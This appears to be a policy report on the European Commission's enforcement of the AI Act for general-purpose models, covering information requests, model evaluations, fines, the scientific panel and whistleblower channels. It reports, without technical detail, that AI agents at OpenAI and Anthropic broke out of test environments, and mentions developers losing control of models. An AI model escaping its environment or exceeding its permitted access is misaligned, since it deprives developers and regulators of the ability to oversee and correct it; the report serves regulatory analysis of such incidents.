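| Step | Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 91 to 93 | Talk to the company before taking any of the next three steps |
| Request for information | 91 | Ask for the company's documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance |
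| Evaluation | 92 | Test the model itself or appoint experts to do so |
| Measures | 93 | Request changes, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine | 101 | Impose up to 3% of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher |

**Dialogue** is optional, and it began before the formal powers took effect. On 31 July, after OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission on their models' break-ins, an official told reporters that the Commission would see whether to "follow up more formally", according to The Indian Express.

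**Requests for information** must state their legal basis, purpose and deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. The Commission can also send one when its panel of independent scientists asks for it and gives good reasons, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*.

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows evaluations to check compliance or to investigate a systemic risk. Under the detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may ask for the model's weights, its source code, access to the servers that host it, and the ability to change its state while it runs. It may demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have. METR obtained roughly this access from Anthropic by agreement, whereas the Commission can set a deadline and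 fine a company that refuses. It can also make the provider switch off any logs that would record the tests, so that the company cannot learn the test questions.

When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contract they have had with a provider in at least the previous 12 months. This safeguard is sensible, but the labs rely on a handful of small evaluation groups, so many of the people who know how to test these models will have had such a contract. The Commission could still appoint them, but the provider could object that they are not independent.

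It is less clear whether the Commission can test a model before release. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) says that it can. But according to *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* (Punto Informatico), a Commission official has said that the EU will not apply the rules during a company's own testing phase unless the model escapes and affects the EU market.

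*Article 93* lets the European Commission ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and authorised representatives, but it does not mention Article 55. The Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", yet it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model whenever this is "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the Commission would have to test the coding agent before demanding a better filter, but not before taking the agent off the market. A court would probably expect it to try the milder measure first.

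The Commission does not have to take these steps in order. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, based on a provisional finding that the provider has broken the Act.

### How large a fine can be

The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act intentionally or negligently, but also for ignoring a request, giving a misleading answer or obstructing an evaluation. The maximum depends on the company's size:

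- With a turnover of EUR 200 million, 3% is EUR 6 million, so the higher limit of EUR 15 million applies.
- With a turnover of EUR 20 billion, 3% is EUR 600 million.

The two limits are equal at a turnover of EUR 500 million. Below that, the fixed amount is a larger share of turnover the smaller the company is. The maximum fine equals 27 days of sales for the company with a turnover of EUR 200 million, compared with 11 days for the larger one. A large developer that could gain a month's lead by skipping tests might accept a fine of 11 days' sales. A year's ban from the EU market would hurt it far more, costing it EUR 4 billion in revenue if a fifth of its sales were there.

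Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It normally has five years to decide, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it ends. The full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* shows that each formal step restarts the five years, even an invitation to a structured dialogue. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. If the invented company released its agent on 15 March 2027 without a proper assessment, it could therefore face a fine as late as March 2037. The EU Code also requires the company to keep its records for ten years.

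### The first requests

The Commission first used these powers on 24 August 2026. This date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents providers. An article by Irish lawyers on Mondaq gives 29 August, but that cannot be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week.

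There were two sets. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules and, where they had not published a summary of their training data, to provide one. Developers of the most advanced models received questions on safety:

- how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or by an AI;
- how much access they give to external evaluators, and what they do with outside recommendations;
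- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

According to Constantin, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later said the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. None of the reported topics concerns how companies decide that a risk is acceptable. The Office may have felt less need to ask about this because signatories must explain it in their Model Reports.

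The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients. But it puts the number of companies questioned about safety at more than 30, so it has probably merged the two sets, and Chinese developers may have had to answer only the questions on copyright.

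Mätzler thinks the requests mark the end of a very cooperative period. The Office now expects that, before a request arrives, a provider will have worked out whether its model poses systemic risk, drafted its documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the EU Code or found another way to comply. The Irish lawyers advise companies to review their answers thoroughly before sending them, since an incomplete answer can itself lead to a fine.

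The documents were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a company into thinking a reply is optional. For certain AI systems, the Act distinguishes simple requests, which a company may decline to answer, from requests by formal decision. But under Article 91, providers of general-purpose models are legally obliged to reply. Euractiv reports that if a provider does not reply, the Commission can send another request before it turns to fines.

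### From questions to a possible investigation

In Lisbon in November, Virkkunen said that the previous Friday, apparently 6 November, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about their agents' break-ins. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had taken place in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

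In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg dates the questions about the incidents to October, so there may have been two rounds of questions.

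The Commission seems to have two legal arguments. The first is the disputed view that the Act applies once a model escapes from a test. Bloomberg's sources mention the second, that the incidents could show that risk assessment failed during internal research. The second argument is better for a model already on sale, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had to assess that model's risks in any case.

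Both arguments have a timing problem. The break-ins took place between April and July, before the power to fine began. EU law does not allow a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time, so the companies could argue that no fine was available. The Commission would have a stronger case over failures that continued after 2 August, such as a company not updating its risk assessment after learning of a breach.

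### Signatories and other companies

The Commission has the same powers over signatories and non-signatories of the EU Code. The AI Office already holds a signatory's Framework and Model Report, but it has to ask Meta, which has not signed, for equivalent documents. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission warned non-signatories that they might receive more requests for information and access.

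Signing a code of practice can also affect a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to consider commitments made under the code when setting the amount. But signing also gives the Office more evidence to use against the company. It is much easier to prove that a company released a model without the safeguards its own Framework required than to prove that its safeguards were inadequate.

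Even so, breaking the EU Code is not automatically illegal. If the hypothetical company sent its Framework to the Office a week late, it would have broken its commitment under the Code. The Commission could fine it only if it showed that the company had also broken the Act, and a week's delay would hardly be enough to show that.

### The scientific panel

The Commission appointed a panel of 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The experts warn the AI Office about systemic risks and advise it on how to classify and test models. The Commission can use its powers in response to a formal warning, or "qualified alert", but does not have to.

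Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts during the year from August 2025, when it could not yet enforce the rules. The panel had no members until ten months into that period.

At a special meeting on 9 October, it discussed incidents in which developers lost control of models, how well people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI. Punto Informatico reports that Virkkunen mentioned incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies the Commission has questioned about such incidents, and also at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators.

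The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung as members. All three helped write the EU Code, so they know better than almost anyone what its measures are for, but they are less well placed to judge whether a failure is the fault of the Code itself. The panel has 60 members and can easily ask others to make that judgment.

### Complaints and whistleblowers

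The AI Office also depends on people telling it what companies leave out. It has launched three channels, which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes:

- Anyone can complain about the provider of an AI system that the Office supervises.
- People who work with providers of AI systems or general-purpose models can report possible violations securely.
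- Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can report its provider.

The public complaint tool covers systems, not models. A user could complain about a chatbot whose maker also developed the model behind it, but the tool does not fit a complaint that a company tested its model badly. Companies that build on a model do have a legal right to complain about its provider, and if the Commission opens proceedings because of their complaint, it must hear them before closing the case. But they may hesitate to accuse a supplier they depend on.

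The whistleblower channel is probably the most valuable check on risk assessment, because only insiders know whether someone chose a safety margin after seeing the score. The Office promises to treat reports confidentially, but that may not reassure an engineer in California, where most of the largest developers are based, because it is doubtful whether EU rules against retaliation would protect her job there.

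### The argument over early enforcement

In a letter sent before the powers took effect, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission's leaders to use them "with confidence and resolve". Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter. Touzet expects the first three to six months to set the tone for years. She wants the Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models and to start with areas such as cyber risk, but warns against neglecting biological risks and loss of control because there has been no visible warning.

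The strongest opposition comes from the US government. In July, the Commission announced a fine of EUR 890 million for Google under the Digital Markets Act, a separate law from the AI Act. President Trump then accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Most of the leading developers are American, so even impartial investigations will fall mainly on American companies. Bloomberg expects proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to raise tensions further.

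Companies are more divided. Meta rejected the EU Code, and lawyers dispute that the Act covers models being tested. But the Digital SME Alliance complained that Europe had responded to the Hugging Face breach with "silence". Its members build products on other companies' models, so they have good reason to want those models checked.

So far the Commission has acted quickly but cautiously. It sent its first requests 22 days after gaining the power, and formal proceedings in December or January would fall within Touzet's six months. In September, a spokesperson said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). By early December, however, the Commission had not fined any company under these rules or publicly ordered one to change or withdraw a model. Questions alone will not satisfy the groups behind the letter,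 who argued that the system's credibility depends on penalties in appropriate cases.

### Whether the AI Office can do the work

The Office is small for its task. A Commission official told Soares in July that the Office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Other counts are close. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports 36 people in the evaluation unit, and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports 40 working on AI safety.

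If 15 companies have models with systemic risk, 38 people is about two and a half per company. METR placed six employees at Anthropic alone. The Office's staff also have to read Model Reports, handle incident reports and prepare cases that well-funded lawyers will contest. The Office will therefore find it hard not to follow Touzet's advice to concentrate on a few providers, even if that leaves smaller signatories largely unchecked.

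The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying and controlling AI systems, as lead scientific adviser. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also provides support, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. According to etailment, the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models.

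### Standards and the next version of the Code

Harmonised standards would make the Office's work easier, because it could check companies against a fixed text. But the European standards bodies have worked mainly on high-risk systems, and no harmonised standard for the duties in Article 55 appears to exist yet. Until one does, the Office has to judge each company's tests, tiers and margins on their merits, which requires expertise it is short of.

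Under the Act, the AI Office should encourage reviews of codes of practice, particularly as standards emerge, but the Act sets no date for one. The EU Code dates from a year before the Hugging Face breach, and by early December 2026 there was no public sign of a formal review. A new version could add a general rule on secure test environments and explain which break-ins count as serious incidents.

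The Office can develop its interpretation of the existing Code in its taskforce with signatories, as it did in July with "marginal risk" clauses. This is much faster than redrafting the Code. But companies that did not sign the Code are also assessed against it, and they are not included in the meetings where the Office explains what it means.
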